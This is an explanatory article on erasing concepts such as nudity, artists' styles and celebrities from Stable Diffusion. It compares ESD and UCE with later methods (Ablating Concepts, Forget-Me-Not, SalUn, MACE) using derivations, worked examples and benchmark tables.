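# ESD and UCE as Baselines in Research on Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models

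## How do ESD and UCE work, and why did others compare against them?

Concept erasure means changing a trained image generator so that it no longer produces a particular thing, such as an object, an artist's style, a person, or a kind of content like nudity. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) and Unified Concept Editing (UCE) are two early erasure methods for Stable Diffusion, an openly released text-to-image model. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced ESD, which briefly retrains part of the network. Later that year, *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023; conference version 2024) described UCE, which computes new weights from a formula and needs no training. In late 2026, researchers who propose new erasure methods still use one or both as baselines for comparison.

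### Noise, prompts and earlier remedies

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. At each step the network takes the current noisy image x and predicts the noise in it. It can do so with a text prompt c, giving the conditional prediction ε(x, c), or with an empty prompt, giving the unconditional prediction ε(x). The difference between the two is the prompt's contribution, and image generators normally exaggerate it:

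guided prediction = ε(x) + α · [ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

This is called classifier-free guidance. If the unconditional prediction at one position in the image is 0.2 and the conditional prediction is 0.5, then with α at 7.5, a common setting, the guided value is 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 2.45.

The prompt influences the image through the cross-attention layers. Each of these layers has two matrices that turn a word's embedding (its numerical representation) into a "key" and a "value". The layer compares the keys with a "query" from each region of the image, and the better a word's key matches the query, the more that word's value affects the region. The other layers process the image without taking the prompt as input.

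Before ESD, there were roughly three ways to keep Stable Diffusion from producing unwanted images. The developers of version 2.0 removed explicit images from the training data and retrained the model, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. On I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, Gandikota and colleagues counted 796 images with exposed body parts from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. An output filter, like the one included with the first release, takes far less computation, but anyone who runs the public code can switch it off. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) adds a term to the guidance formula that steers each image away from unsafe content during generation, but a user with the code can remove that term too. Gandikota and colleagues therefore designed ESD to change the model's weights, and claimed that even a user who has the weights could not get around it.

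### ESD: guidance in reverse, made permanent

ESD starts from a statement about probabilities. Let P₀(x) be the probability that the original model produces image x, and P₀(c | x) the probability that the label c, say "Van Gogh", fits that image. Up to a constant, the edited model should follow

P(x) ∝ P₀(x) / P₀(c | x)^η

so that an image becomes less likely the more it looks like a Van Gogh. The number η sets how harsh the penalty is.

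Nobody can compute these probabilities for whole images, but a diffusion model needs only their slopes. Take logarithms, use Bayes' rule to replace P₀(c | x) with P₀(x | c)P(c)/P₀(x), and differentiate with respect to x. P(c) does not depend on the image, so it drops out and leaves

∇log P₀(x) − η · [∇log P₀(x | c) − ∇log P₀(x)]

Each of these slopes corresponds, up to a common factor, to a noise prediction (the link is a result called Tweedie's formula). Writing ε₀ for the predictions of the original, frozen model gives ESD's training target:

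target = ε₀(x) − η · [ε₀(x, c) − ε₀(x)]

This is the guidance formula with the sign of the prompt's contribution reversed. In the example above, that contribution is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the target is −0.1 at η = 1 and −0.7 at η = 3. Ordinary guidance then amplifies the reversal whenever a user types the erased name. If training matches the η = 1 target exactly and leaves the unconditional prediction at 0.2, the guided value becomes 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.3) = −2.05, compared with 2.45 in the unedited model.

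Training uses two copies of the network, one edited and one frozen. The edited copy generates a partly denoised image from the prompt c. The frozen copy predicts the noise in that image twice, with and without the prompt, and a gradient step moves the edited copy's prediction towards the target. Gandikota and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times, one image at a time. Training needs no outside images because the model generates its own. This makes training slower because, as Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *GEM*, every step first has to run the image generator part of the way.

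ESD's derivation concerns all the images the model produces, but its training loss applies only to predictions made with the prompt c. How far the erasure spreads to other prompts depends on which weights training changes, which is why ESD has two main forms.

ESD-x tunes only the cross-attention layers. The effect stays close to the erased name, which suits artists: removing Van Gogh should leave other painters alone. ESD-u tunes only the other layers, so the concept weakens even when the prompt never mentions it. That suits nudity, which many I2P prompts produce without asking for it. When the authors erased Van Gogh with ESD-u, other artists' styles lost some of their features as well. (These definitions come from the ESD paper. The UCE paper describes ESD-u in one place as freezing everything except cross-attention and in another as tuning everything except cross-attention. Only the second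 matches.)

### What ESD's own tests found

To remove nudity, the ESD paper trained ESD-u on the single word "nudity" and tested it on all 4,703 I2P prompts. The number of images in which NudeNet, an automatic detector, found exposed body parts fell 83%, from 796 to 134, compared with 417 for the retrained version 2.0. The comparison with SLD is less clear. An appendix scores the same prompts using NudeNet together with a second, more conservative classifier. On the sexual prompts, ESD-u lowers the average probability of unsafe content from 0.35 to 0.16, while SLD lowers it to 0.14 at its medium setting and 0.06 at its maximum. The paper's conclusion describes the two methods as "comparable", which seems right.

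Raising η erases more of the target concept but also does more damage to other images. At η = 1, 3 and 10, ESD-u removed 83%, 88% and 92% of the nudity cases, while a classifier's accuracy on images of ordinary objects fell by 7%, 14% and 34%. Going from 3 to 10 therefore removed only 4 percentage points more of the nudity cases but more than doubled the drop in accuracy.

In the style test, thirteen participants saw five real works by an artist and then one more image, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made it. The test covered four contemporary artists and one manga series. Genuine works averaged 3.85 and images from unedited Stable Diffusion 3.21, slightly above the 3.16 for real works by a similar artist. Erasing the artist's style with ESD-x lowered the rating to 1.12, compared with 2.00 for SLD and 2.22 for a negative prompt, a common way of telling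 the generator what to avoid. The panel was small, but the gap is wide. The same participants also rated images in the styles of artists who had not been erased from the model. ESD-x scored 2.92 there, better than SLD's 2.50 and the negative prompt's 2.44, but below the unedited model's 3.21. The ESD paper concludes that ESD does not interfere with other styles, though it would be safer to say that it interferes less than SLD or a negative prompt.

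Objects were harder to erase. The ESD paper tested ten ESD-u models, each with one of ten easily recognised classes erased, such as "golf ball" or "parachute". It used a standard image classifier to label 500 images per class, generated from the prompt "an image of a [class name]". Average accuracy fell from 78.2% to 12.6% on the erased class, but it also fell from 78.2% to 63.2% on the other nine, a relative drop of about a fifth. For "church", accuracy fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%; ESD had removed the crosses but left the buildings. The paper lists incomplete erasure and interference with other classes as limitations.

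They also checked whether ESD only blocks a specific word. They used ESD-x to erase five paraphrases of "Eiffel Tower", such as "Famous Tower in Paris", and then prompted for "Eiffel Tower" by name. The tower appeared in 38 of 100 images on average, down from 79 before erasure. Erasing a phrase therefore also affects its synonyms, but here it removed only about half of the towers.

### UCE: solving for the new weights

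UCE has no training loop. It edits only the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers, and it computes the edit by solving a least-squares problem, the same kind of calculation used to fit a line through points.

Let W₀ be one of the old matrices and W its replacement. Put the embeddings of the concepts to erase in the columns of a matrix C, and the outputs they should now produce in the columns of V. For an artist, the new output is whatever W₀ produces for a bland substitute such as "art"; for nudity it is the output for an empty prompt. The columns of a third matrix, P, hold the concepts to preserve. UCE looks for the W that minimises

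‖WC − V‖² + ‖WP − W₀P‖²

The first term redirects the erased concepts and the second holds the preserved ones in place. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives W(CCᵀ + PPᵀ) = VCᵀ + W₀PPᵀ, and therefore

W = (VCᵀ + W₀PPᵀ)(CCᵀ + PPᵀ)⁻¹

"Closed-form" here means evaluating one formula once per matrix. The whole edit takes less than a minute, and C can hold many concepts at once.

A two-dimensional example shows how UCE can distort a concept that is on neither the erase list nor the preserve list. Let the original matrix W₀ be the identity, which returns every input unchanged. The concept to erase is (1, 0), its new output is (0, 1), and the only concept to preserve is (0, 1). CCᵀ + PPᵀ is then also the identity, so its inverse changes nothing, and the new matrix has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). This matrix meets both of UCE's goals exactly, since it sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and leaves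 (0, 1) unchanged. But it also sends (0.8, 0.6), which is on neither list, to (0, 1.4), removing the first component and more than doubling the second. The distortion occurs because (0.8, 0.6) partly resembles the erased concept.

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so a short list of concepts does not determine the matrix, and the inverse does not exist. UCE fixes this by also preserving every coordinate direction a little. *Empty SPACE* (Novello and Tonello, 2026) writes the same fix as a third term, λ‖W − W₀‖², which penalises any change to the old weights. This term protects unlisted concepts but weakens the erasure. In the toy case with λ = 1, the bystander moves only to (0.4, 1.0), but the erased concept moves only halfway to its target, to (0.5, 0.5).

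Gandikota and colleagues repeated the ten-class object test with UCE, without listing any objects to preserve. The figures below are classification accuracies in per cent.

| Erased class | Erased class: unedited | ESD-u | UCE | Other nine: unedited | ESD-u | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 73.8 | 54.2 | 8.4 | 78.7 | 71.6 | 80.2 |
| Garbage truck | 85.4 | 10.4 | 14.8 | 77.4 | 51.5 | 78.7 |
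| French horn | 99.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 75.8 | 49.4 | 77.0 |
| Average of all ten | 78.2 | 12.6 | 2.6 | 78.2 | 63.2 | 79.8 |

UCE does much better on both counts, but the test favors it. Every prompt contains the name of the object, and UCE edits the layers that respond to names, while ESD-u is the form of ESD built for prompts that leave the name out. On I2P, where prompts often leave it out, ESD-u cut nudity detections by 64% and UCE by 49%, about the same as ESD-x. The ESD paper's counts give 83% for ESD-u on the same prompts with the same detector. The two papers probably tallied detections differently, so their percentages should not be compared directly. UCE still changed ordinary images less than either form of ESD.

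UCE's main selling point was scale. The UCE paper tested this by erasing some of 1,000 artists, preserving the rest, and generating images from everyday captions. It evaluated them with FID, a distance from real photographs for which lower is better, and CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. The unedited model had an FID of 14.49 and a CLIP score of 31.32. Erasing 100 artists hardly changed these figures, to 15.09 and 30.08. Erasing 500 ruined the model, with an FID of 72.40 and a CLIP score of 21.06, even though the edit explicitly protected the other 500 artists. Everyday captions don't name artists, so the damage had spread well beyond art. The paper suggests that a model needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general abilities. The toy case offers a simpler explanation, that redirecting each concept also alters related concepts that aren't on the list,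 and these errors add up.

### Why the two became baselines

Some researchers give practical reasons for choosing ESD and UCE. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with erasure methods that have public implementations or ready-made checkpoints, including ESD and UCE. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) takes ESD, UCE and its other baselines from their official repositories "to ensure fair and reproducible comparison".

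The other likely reasons are inferences from what the two original papers supplied. Both methods need little more than the concept's name, so researchers with a new target don't have to collect images. Some targets don't require training either, because the download page for *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* offers copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with nudity already erased by ESD-u and six styles, including Van Gogh's, erased by ESD-x. Version 1.4 remained a common test bed, so later researchers didn't have to adapt old methods to a new model. The tests are also easy to reuse. I2P comes with fixed prompts and random seeds, and the object test needs only one sentence template and a public classifier. The UCE paper benefited from this early, since the ESD-u column in its object table matches the ESD paper's figures exactly.

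ESD's early release must have helped make it a common baseline. It came out in March 2023, and Gandikota and colleagues list only one concurrent work on its project page, *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. ESD and UCE also belong to different families of methods, gradient training and closed-form editing respectively, so a new paper can cover both families with just two baselines.

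Later papers still compare against one or both methods. In October, *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 100 successive erasures of celebrities, then of styles, then of objects and characters, and included both in all three results tables. In November, *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) included UCE in a comparison on I2P prompts, where it averaged 33.8, slightly below the unedited model's 35.0 (higher is better).

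ESD has also been adapted to newer generators. *Z-Erase* (2026) reports results for ESD-x and ESD-u on Z-Image Turbo, a model that processes text and image in a single stream and so lacks the separate cross-attention layers on which ESD's two forms depend. The fine-tuning baselines worked there only inside a framework that *Z-Erase* introduced to stop the model from collapsing, so the results measure ESD's training target within that framework.

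## How do Ablating Concepts, Forget-Me-Not, SalUn and MACE differ from them?

*Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) and *Forget-Me-Not* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) both came out in March 2023, within weeks of the ESD paper. They address the same problem as ESD, but neither tests against it. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) followed in October 2023 and *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) in March 2024. By then ESD's code was public, and both papers tested against it; MACE also tested against UCE. The scores below come from these original papers, in which each new method's inventors ran it themselves. They show how the methods compared in 2023 and early 2024.

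### Ablating Concepts: choosing what appears instead

ESD pushes the model away from a concept without specifying what it should draw instead. Ablating Concepts (Kumari et al.) lets the user choose the replacement. For each target, the user names a broader or similar "anchor" concept, such as "cat" for "Grumpy Cat", "robot" for "R2D2", or a generic painting for a Van Gogh. After the edit, a prompt for Grumpy Cat should produce an ordinary cat.

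Put precisely, the images that the edited model makes from the target prompt c should follow the same distribution as those the original model makes from the anchor prompt a. The method measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For a diffusion model this divergence splits into one term per denoising step. At each step the model draws a slightly cleaner image from a normal distribution of fixed width, and the divergence between two such distributions depends only on the squared distance between their centres. The predicted noise determines the centres, so training only has to reduce

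‖ε(x, a) − ε(x, c)‖²

where x is a noisy image of the anchor. To save memory, the anchor prediction comes from the network in training, not from a frozen copy, but the gradient step treats it as a constant.

Unlike the model-based version just described, the noise-based version trains on deliberately mislabeled pictures. It pairs the prompt "photo of a Grumpy Cat" with a generated image of some other cat, adds noise to the image, and trains the network in the usual way to predict that noise. This version took 200 training steps, compared with 100 for the model-based version, and did worse on characters such as Nemo and R2D2, so Kumari and colleagues used the model-based version for their later experiments.

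In the earlier numerical example for ESD, the unconditional (blank-prompt) prediction was 0.2 and the prediction for the erased name was 0.5. Suppose that the prediction for the substitute, "cat", is 0.4. Ablating Concepts trains the erased name towards 0.4, and guidance at 7.5 turns this into 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.2 = 1.7, the same value the model would use for a cat. ESD at η = 1 trains it towards −0.1, which guidance turns into −2.05, a value that doesn't correspond to any particular concept. This target of −0.1 is as far from the blank-prompt prediction as the original prediction was, but in the opposite direction. The target would match the blank-prompt prediction only at η = 0, although *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark of erasure methods, describes ESD as remapping the concept to a blank prompt. UCE is closer to Ablating Concepts in this respect, since it also uses a chosen substitute.

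Ablating Concepts needs captions and images of the anchor before training. To erase Grumpy Cat, Kumari and colleagues used ChatGPT to write 200 captions containing the word "cat", generated 1,000 images from them with Stable Diffusion, and then changed "cat" to "Grumpy Cat" in the captions. Because the target's name contains the anchor's, training also includes the unchanged captions with their images, which preserves the concept "cat". Training for 100 steps takes about three minutes on two GPUs. The method adds noise to the stored images, so it avoids the slow image generation that ESD needs at every step.

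There is little evidence on how much the choice of anchor matters. When erasing Grumpy Cat, Kumari and colleagues replaced the anchor "cat" with "British Shorthair cat" and with "Felidae", the cat family, and Grumpy Cat disappeared both times. They call the method robust to the choice of anchor, but this test covered only one target, and all the anchors were cats. An anchor can also be a paraphrase of the target prompt rather than a broader concept. They used paraphrases for prompts that make Stable Diffusion reproduce a training image almost exactly. Across eight such prompts, the share of near-copies fell from 60.1% to 0.3%.

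Kumari and colleagues did not compare Ablating Concepts with ESD or UCE. Their baselines were negative prompts, SLD, and a method that trains the model to predict badly on the target. General image quality fell only slightly, with FID on everyday captions rising from 16.35 to an average of 16.99. But after they removed Van Gogh's style, the model still generated *The Starry Night* when prompted with its title, and its imitations of Monet got slightly worse.

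### Forget-Me-Not: taking attention away from the name

Forget-Me-Not, by Zhang and colleagues, works on the link between the name and the image. It finds the positions of the target's name, such as "Elon Musk", in the prompt and squares the attention weights from each region of the image to those positions. It then adds up the squares over all the cross-attention layers and takes gradient steps to shrink the sum. The attention weights over a prompt always sum to one, so any weight the name loses goes to the rest of the prompt.

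So nobody has to choose a replacement. The paper also uses the edit to recover meanings hidden by a dominant one. Prompts for "James Bond" mostly produced images of Daniel Craig before the edit, and other Bond actors appeared after it. "A photo of a mango" consistently produced dogs, apparently because Mango is a popular pet name, and the edit brought back the fruit.

Unlike ESD, Forget-Me-Not needs a few reference images of the target, real or generated, because it measures attention on noisy versions of them. For nudity, Zhang and colleagues used eight images generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 itself. For concepts that are hard to describe in words, an optional first stage, textual inversion, learns a new embedding from the reference images. Using this embedding often preserved more of the original pose and detail, but for "airplane" it failed, while the plain word worked. The edit can take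 as few as 35 steps, or about 30 seconds, though some concepts needed settings adjusted by hand.

Forget-Me-Not doesn't compare its method with ESD or UCE either. It uses two simple baselines, removing the word from the model's vocabulary and training the target's name on unrelated images. To measure forgetting, Zhang and colleagues use textual inversion to recover an embedding from pictures of the target, then measure its similarity to the embedding of the target's name. The similarity fell from 0.916 to 0.684 for Van Gogh, from 0.943 to 0.848 for Elon Musk, and from 0.877 to 0.808 for "horse". This is a weak test because they count any decrease as successful forgetting.

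### SalUn: choosing the weights one by one

SalUn comes from machine unlearning, the study of how to remove the influence of particular training data from a model. The ideal result is a model retrained from scratch without the data, and researchers judge methods that need less compute by how closely their results match it.

ESD's two forms select weights by the type of layer. Fan and colleagues select them individually, and differently for each concept. They compute the model's ordinary training loss on the images to forget, then its gradient with respect to every weight. A large gradient means that a small change to that weight strongly affects how the model handles those images. With a threshold γ, the mask for a weight w is

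m = 1 if |∂L/∂w| ≥ γ, and 0 otherwise

By default γ is the median, so half of the weights can change and the other half stay frozen.

The selected weights then learn a wrong association. For a generator, training reduces

‖ε(x, c′) − ε(x, c)‖² + β · (ordinary training loss on images to keep)

where x is a noisy image of the forgotten concept c, and c′ is some other concept. When the target was nudity, c′ was "a photo of a person wearing clothes". The first term closely resembles the loss in Ablating Concepts, except that the images show the target and c′ does not have to be a broader concept. Kumari and colleagues had already tried training on target images, and found it slightly better for styles and worse for specific characters and objects. What SalUn mainly adds is the mask. Fan and colleagues checked its importance by masking weights at random, and the model then sometimes produced noise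 for the forgotten class and poorer images of other classes.

SalUn's mask requires only a loss with a gradient, not prompts or denoising, so the method also works on image classifiers. There, it gives each image to be forgotten a random wrong label and trains the selected weights on those labels, along with the correct labels of the remaining images. Fan and colleagues tested this by making a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, forget a random tenth of its training data. They compared it with a model retrained without those images on four measures: accuracy on the forgotten images, on the kept images and on new images, and resistance to an attack that guesses which images were in the training data. SalUn differed from the retrained model by 1.15 percentage points on average, compared with 7.15 for the same random labelling without the mask and 2.26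 for the best competing method.

To compare SalUn with ESD, Fan and colleagues erased the same ten object classes as the ESD paper, one at a time, using the same prompt. After SalUn, a classifier failed to recognise the erased class in 99.82% of images on average, compared with 99.40% for ESD and 42.54% for Forget-Me-Not. On the classes to be kept, average FID was 1.22 for SalUn, 1.49 for ESD and 1.30 for Forget-Me-Not. SalUn's lead over ESD is narrow, and ESD had the better FID on four of the ten classes.

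ESD also did much better here than in its own paper. After erasure, the classifier recognised a church in 1.4% of images, compared with 54.2% in the ESD paper. The two groups must have run ESD with different settings.

### MACE: UCE's formula plus an adapter for each concept

In MACE, Lu and colleagues begin with the words surrounding a concept, because a prompt can evoke it even without the concept's own embedding. The text encoder processes the whole prompt at once, so each word's embedding contains information about the others. When the researchers replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt marker, Stable Diffusion still drew a puppy.

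This first stage is UCE's least-squares edit with different inputs. The matrix C holds the words that accompany the erased concept, such as "a photo of" in "a photo of an airplane", instead of the concept. V holds the outputs for those words when "sky" replaces "airplane". MACE fills the preserve list with embeddings from MS-COCO, a large set of photographs with everyday captions, and users can add names they want to protect.

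The second stage deals with the target's name. For each concept, MACE trains a small adapter called a LoRA, which adds the product of two very thin matrices to a large weight matrix. At the thinnest setting, which MACE uses, the adapter for a 320 by 768 matrix has 1,088 numbers to train instead of 245,760. Stable Diffusion draws eight images of the concept, a segmentation model outlines the object in each, and training reduces the attention from the outlined area to the target's name. This is Forget-Me-Not's loss, limited to the outlined area.

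MACE also concentrates this training on late denoising steps, which determine whose face appears after early steps have established that the image will contain one. If training leaves the early steps alone, erasing Bill Clinton should do less damage to the model's images of Bill Murray.

The third stage merges the adapters into a single matrix that gives, for each target's embeddings, the same output as that target's own adapter, while leaving the preserved concepts unchanged. This is again a least-squares problem with a closed-form solution. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) accordingly lists MACE with UCE among the closed-form methods, though MACE's middle stage trains the adapters by ordinary gradient training. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) points out that training one adapter per concept takes a lot of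 compute, and that MACE can't be used on autoregressive generators because it relies on denoising, which they don't use. The same paper uses UCE as a baseline because it has neither problem.

### Erasing 100 concepts at once

Lu and colleagues tested large-scale erasure on 200 celebrities whom Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws recognisably. They erased 1, 5, 10 or 100 of them, kept a separate group of 100, and ran face recognition on the generated images. They also erased 100 celebrities with parts of MACE left out, and those results show how much the later stages matter.

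| Version of MACE | Erased celebrities recognised (%) | Kept celebrities recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 96.48 | 93.88 |
| First stage only | 67.79 | 85.05 |
| With adapters, simply averaged | 0.08 | 32.16 |
| With adapters, merged by least squares | 18.70 | 61.78 |
| Full method, with training on late steps | 4.31 | 84.56 |

Averaging the adapters erased nearly all the targeted celebrities, but it also made most of the celebrities meant to be kept unrecognisable. The full MACE method kept most of them recognisable. Its overall score still fell noticeably as the number of erasures rose from 10 to 100, which Lu and colleagues describe as a limit on scaling to thousands.

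MACE also erases 100 artists while keeping 100 others, and compares the results directly with those of ESD and UCE. The first two columns of the table give CLIP scores for prompts naming the artists, and the last two give results for everyday captions from MS-COCO.

| Method | Erased artists (lower is better) | Kept artists (higher is better) | Difference | FID, everyday captions | CLIP score, everyday captions |
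|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 29.63 | 28.90 | −0.73 | 14.04 | 31.34 |
| ESD-u | 19.66 | 19.55 | −0.11 | 17.07 | 27.76 |
| ESD-x | 20.89 | 21.21 | 0.32 | 15.19 | 29.52 |
| UCE | 21.31 | 25.70 | 4.39 | 77.72 | 19.17 |
| MACE | 22.59 | 28.58 | 5.99 | 12.71 | 29.51 |

MACE has the best overall score, which is the difference between the first two columns, even though it erased the artists least thoroughly of the four. It scored best because it left the other 100 artists almost unchanged, while both forms of ESD lost them along with the erased ones.

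UCE's FID of 77.72 is much higher than the 15.09 that Gandikota and colleagues reported after erasing the same number of artists, probably because the preserve lists differed. Their test protected the other 900 of 1,000 artists. Lu and colleagues note that UCE preserved only 100 people in their celebrity test, and presumably it did the same in their artist test. When Gandikota and colleagues erased 500 artists and protected 500, they got a similar FID of 72.40. UCE's damage therefore seems to depend less on how many concepts it erases than on how long the erase list is relative to the preserve list.

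MACE also had an advantage in the last two columns because its preserve list includes embeddings from MS-COCO, the dataset that supplied the test captions. UCE's formula could protect the same material, so some of the gap may come from differences between the preserve lists.

The margins were smaller on single objects. Lu and colleagues erased the CIFAR-10 classes one at a time and combined three measures into a score out of 100: how thoroughly the class was erased, how thoroughly its synonyms were erased, and how well the other nine classes were preserved. MACE averaged 92.61, UCE 85.48, ESD-u 83.69 and ESD-x 76.91. However, Lu and colleagues tuned the strength of MACE's preservation term for each class, from 0.1 to 1,000, but ran the older methods with their recommended settings. On the I2P prompts, NudeNet detected 111 exposed body parts after MACE, 123 after ESD-u and 182 after UCE, compared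 with 743 for the unedited model.

### The faults that each method set out to fix

Neither of the two papers from March 2023 criticises ESD. *Ablating Concepts* (Kumari et al.) mentions it as concurrent work and encourages readers to look at it, and *Forget-Me-Not* (Zhang et al.) doesn't cite it. The objection that would justify an anchor comes from *All but One* (2023), which says that ESD tends to turn the erased concept into something completely unrelated and to disturb the content and layout of images that should not change. The same paper also criticises the anchor approach because its effect leaks into nearby concepts.

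Fan and colleagues see instability as ESD's main fault, especially with low-quality images. In their test on a small diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, retraining without the forgotten class gave an FID of 11.69 on the other classes, SalUn gave 11.21, and ESD gave 17.37. In their table, all three methods forget the class in 100% of images, although the text mentions a 0.84% deficit for SalUn that the table doesn't show. They suspect that ESD scored 100% partly because it drew the forgotten class too badly for the classifier to recognise. The criticism is convincing for that small model, but much less so for Stable Diffusion, where ESD's FID was close to SalUn's.

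Lu and colleagues object that ESD and UCE treat only the target phrase and overlook the information about it carried by the surrounding words. Their experiments don't isolate this fault, since every version of MACE in the celebrity test includes the stage meant to fix it. They have better evidence that both methods run into problems when erasing many concepts. UCE's ability to draw the kept celebrities fell quickly once it had erased more than ten. ESD removed the celebrities it was meant to erase, but after it had erased 100, many of its images for those names no longer contained a face.

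## How do ESD and UCE score in shared benchmarks?

Most of the scores so far come from researchers testing their own methods, and each paper chose its own targets, prompts and measures. *UNLEARNCANVAS* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten erasure methods and found that the number of objects tested ranged from one to 31. According to *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024), the ESD and UCE papers used only one prompt per concept outside their nudity tests. A shared benchmark gives every method the same test, but someone still has to decide how to set up each method. These decisions probably matter, because UCE's results differ so much between benchmarks.

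### UnlearnCanvas: thorough erasure, poor retention

Every picture in the UnlearnCanvas dataset has two labels, one for its object and one for its style. The researchers collected 20 photographs of each of 20 kinds of object, such as dogs, towers and flames, and used an online image service to redraw them all in 60 styles. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these pictures and trained classifiers to recognise the styles and objects. The style classifier was right for 98.8% of the images the fine-tuned model generated. The same approach with WikiArt, a collection of real artworks, reached 41.2%.

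Zhang and colleagues ran nine methods on 50 of the styles and all 20 objects, erasing one concept at a time. Unlearning accuracy is the share of images generated from prompts naming the erased concept in which the classifier does not recognise that concept. In-domain retention is the classifier's accuracy on other concepts of the same kind (the other 19 objects, if an object was erased), and cross-domain retention is its accuracy on concepts of the other kind (here, the styles). All figures except FID are percentages.

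| Method | Erased object | Other objects kept | Styles kept | Erased style | Other styles kept | Objects kept | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92.15 | 55.78 | 44.23 | 98.58 | 80.97 | 93.96 | 65.55 |
| UCE | 94.31 | 39.35 | 34.67 | 98.40 | 60.22 | 47.71 | 182.01 |
| SalUn | 86.91 | 96.35 | 99.59 | 86.26 | 90.39 | 95.08 | 61.05 |
| Ablating Concepts | 46.67 | 90.11 | 81.97 | 60.82 | 96.01 | 92.70 | 54.21 |
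| Forget-Me-Not | 45.64 | 90.63 | 73.46 | 88.48 | 56.77 | 46.60 | 131.37 |

ESD and UCE erased more thoroughly than the other seven methods, but UCE had the worst retention after erasing an object. SalUn had the best balance of erasure and retention, but four of its inventors helped create this benchmark, and they tuned SalUn's settings with a grid search while running ESD with the settings from its paper. This makes the comparison less even, though it doesn't mean SalUn's scores are wrong.

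When ESD was prompted for an erased object, the classifier usually labelled its images "sea" or "trees", because they contained wavy textures and no clear object. This fits with ESD not using a chosen substitute for the erased object.

Both methods had trouble with narrower targets that combined an object and a style, such as dogs in Van Gogh style. ESD erased the target combination in 91.42% of images, but preserved other objects in that style in only 4.88% and the same object in other styles in 14.72%. UCE's figures were 75.97%, 4.53% and 5.72%. UCE also preserved only 35.42% of completely unrelated combinations, compared with 84.38% for ESD.

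Erasing six styles in succession reduced average retention from 77.46% after the first style to 12.95% after the sixth with ESD, and from 81.42% to 11.31% with UCE. Erasure of the first style also weakened from 100% to 75% with ESD, but not with UCE.

UnlearnCanvas is still in use. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the main test for a method that replaces parts of the image representation during generation.

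### The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark and EMMA: UCE does much better

Moon and colleagues chose 33 targets that someone might want to remove: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten characters such as Pikachu, and three kinds of unsafe content. They left out everyday objects, such as cars, because few people would need to erase them. Each target has 16,000 prompts, most written by a language model. The benchmark measures six things: whether the target is gone and the images still look good, whether images match their prompts, whether the model can still generate related concepts, whether erasure holds in other languages, whether it withstands attacks, and how much computation it takes.

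The table gives averages over the four categories, excluding the attacks. ImageReward is a model's estimate of how highly people would rate an image's fit to its prompt.

| Measure | Unedited | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target still appears (%) | 64.9 | 14.3 | 25.0 | 14.8 |
| Same, with prompts in five other languages (%) | 48.9 | 6.9 | 11.6 | 12.2 |
| Related concepts drawn correctly (%) | 59.2 | 26.0 | 53.5 | 30.6 |
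| Rest of the prompt drawn correctly (%) | 56.4 | 54.8 | 57.7 | 56.6 |
| FID, everyday captions (lower is better) | 13.20 | 14.53 | 13.82 | 15.30 |
| ImageReward, everyday captions | 0.172 | −0.082 | 0.193 | −0.345 |
| Aesthetic score, target prompts | 5.343 | 5.265 | 5.339 | 5.262 |
| Minutes per edit | 0 | 106.0 | 0.1 | 140.3 |

UCE preserves related concepts better than the six other methods in this benchmark, and it has the best average rank. ESD comes fifth of seven and MACE sixth. For each target, the related concepts are the 100 dictionary words closest to it according to CLIP, a model that matches text with images. These words can be unexpected, such as "banana" for Pikachu, which is yellow. The prompt "a photo of banana" produced a banana in eight of ten images before Pikachu was erased, and afterward in two with ESD, six with UCE and four with MACE.

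Results differ widely between categories, which the averages do not show. After UCE, the target still appeared in 0.1% of images for celebrities, 3.4% for characters, 36.3% for styles and 60.3% for unsafe content. The unedited model's figure for unsafe content was 64.7%. UCE therefore preserved other concepts well in the styles and unsafe content categories partly because it erased the targets weakly. Its results on characters are better evidence in its favour, because the target rarely appeared and the edited model still drew related concepts correctly in 50.3% of images, compared with 57.8% before editing.

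The averaging method puts MACE at a disadvantage because the three unsafe concepts, on which it did badly, count as much as the ten celebrities. When every concept counts equally, MACE's FID is 13.31, better than UCE's 13.78. Small differences in the style and character scores mean little, since the model that detects these concepts was right only about 83% of the time in its own tests.

*EMMA* is broader, with 206 concepts, and tests five methods with prompts that describe a concept without naming it. It also measures separately how well the methods keep random concepts and concepts similar to the target. These are its object results, in per cent:

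| Measure | Unedited | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased, prompts with the name | 5.7 | 89.7 | 82.6 | 98.6 |
| Erased, long descriptions | 23.2 | 61.7 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Random objects kept | 94.4 | 87.8 | 93.4 | 91.6 |
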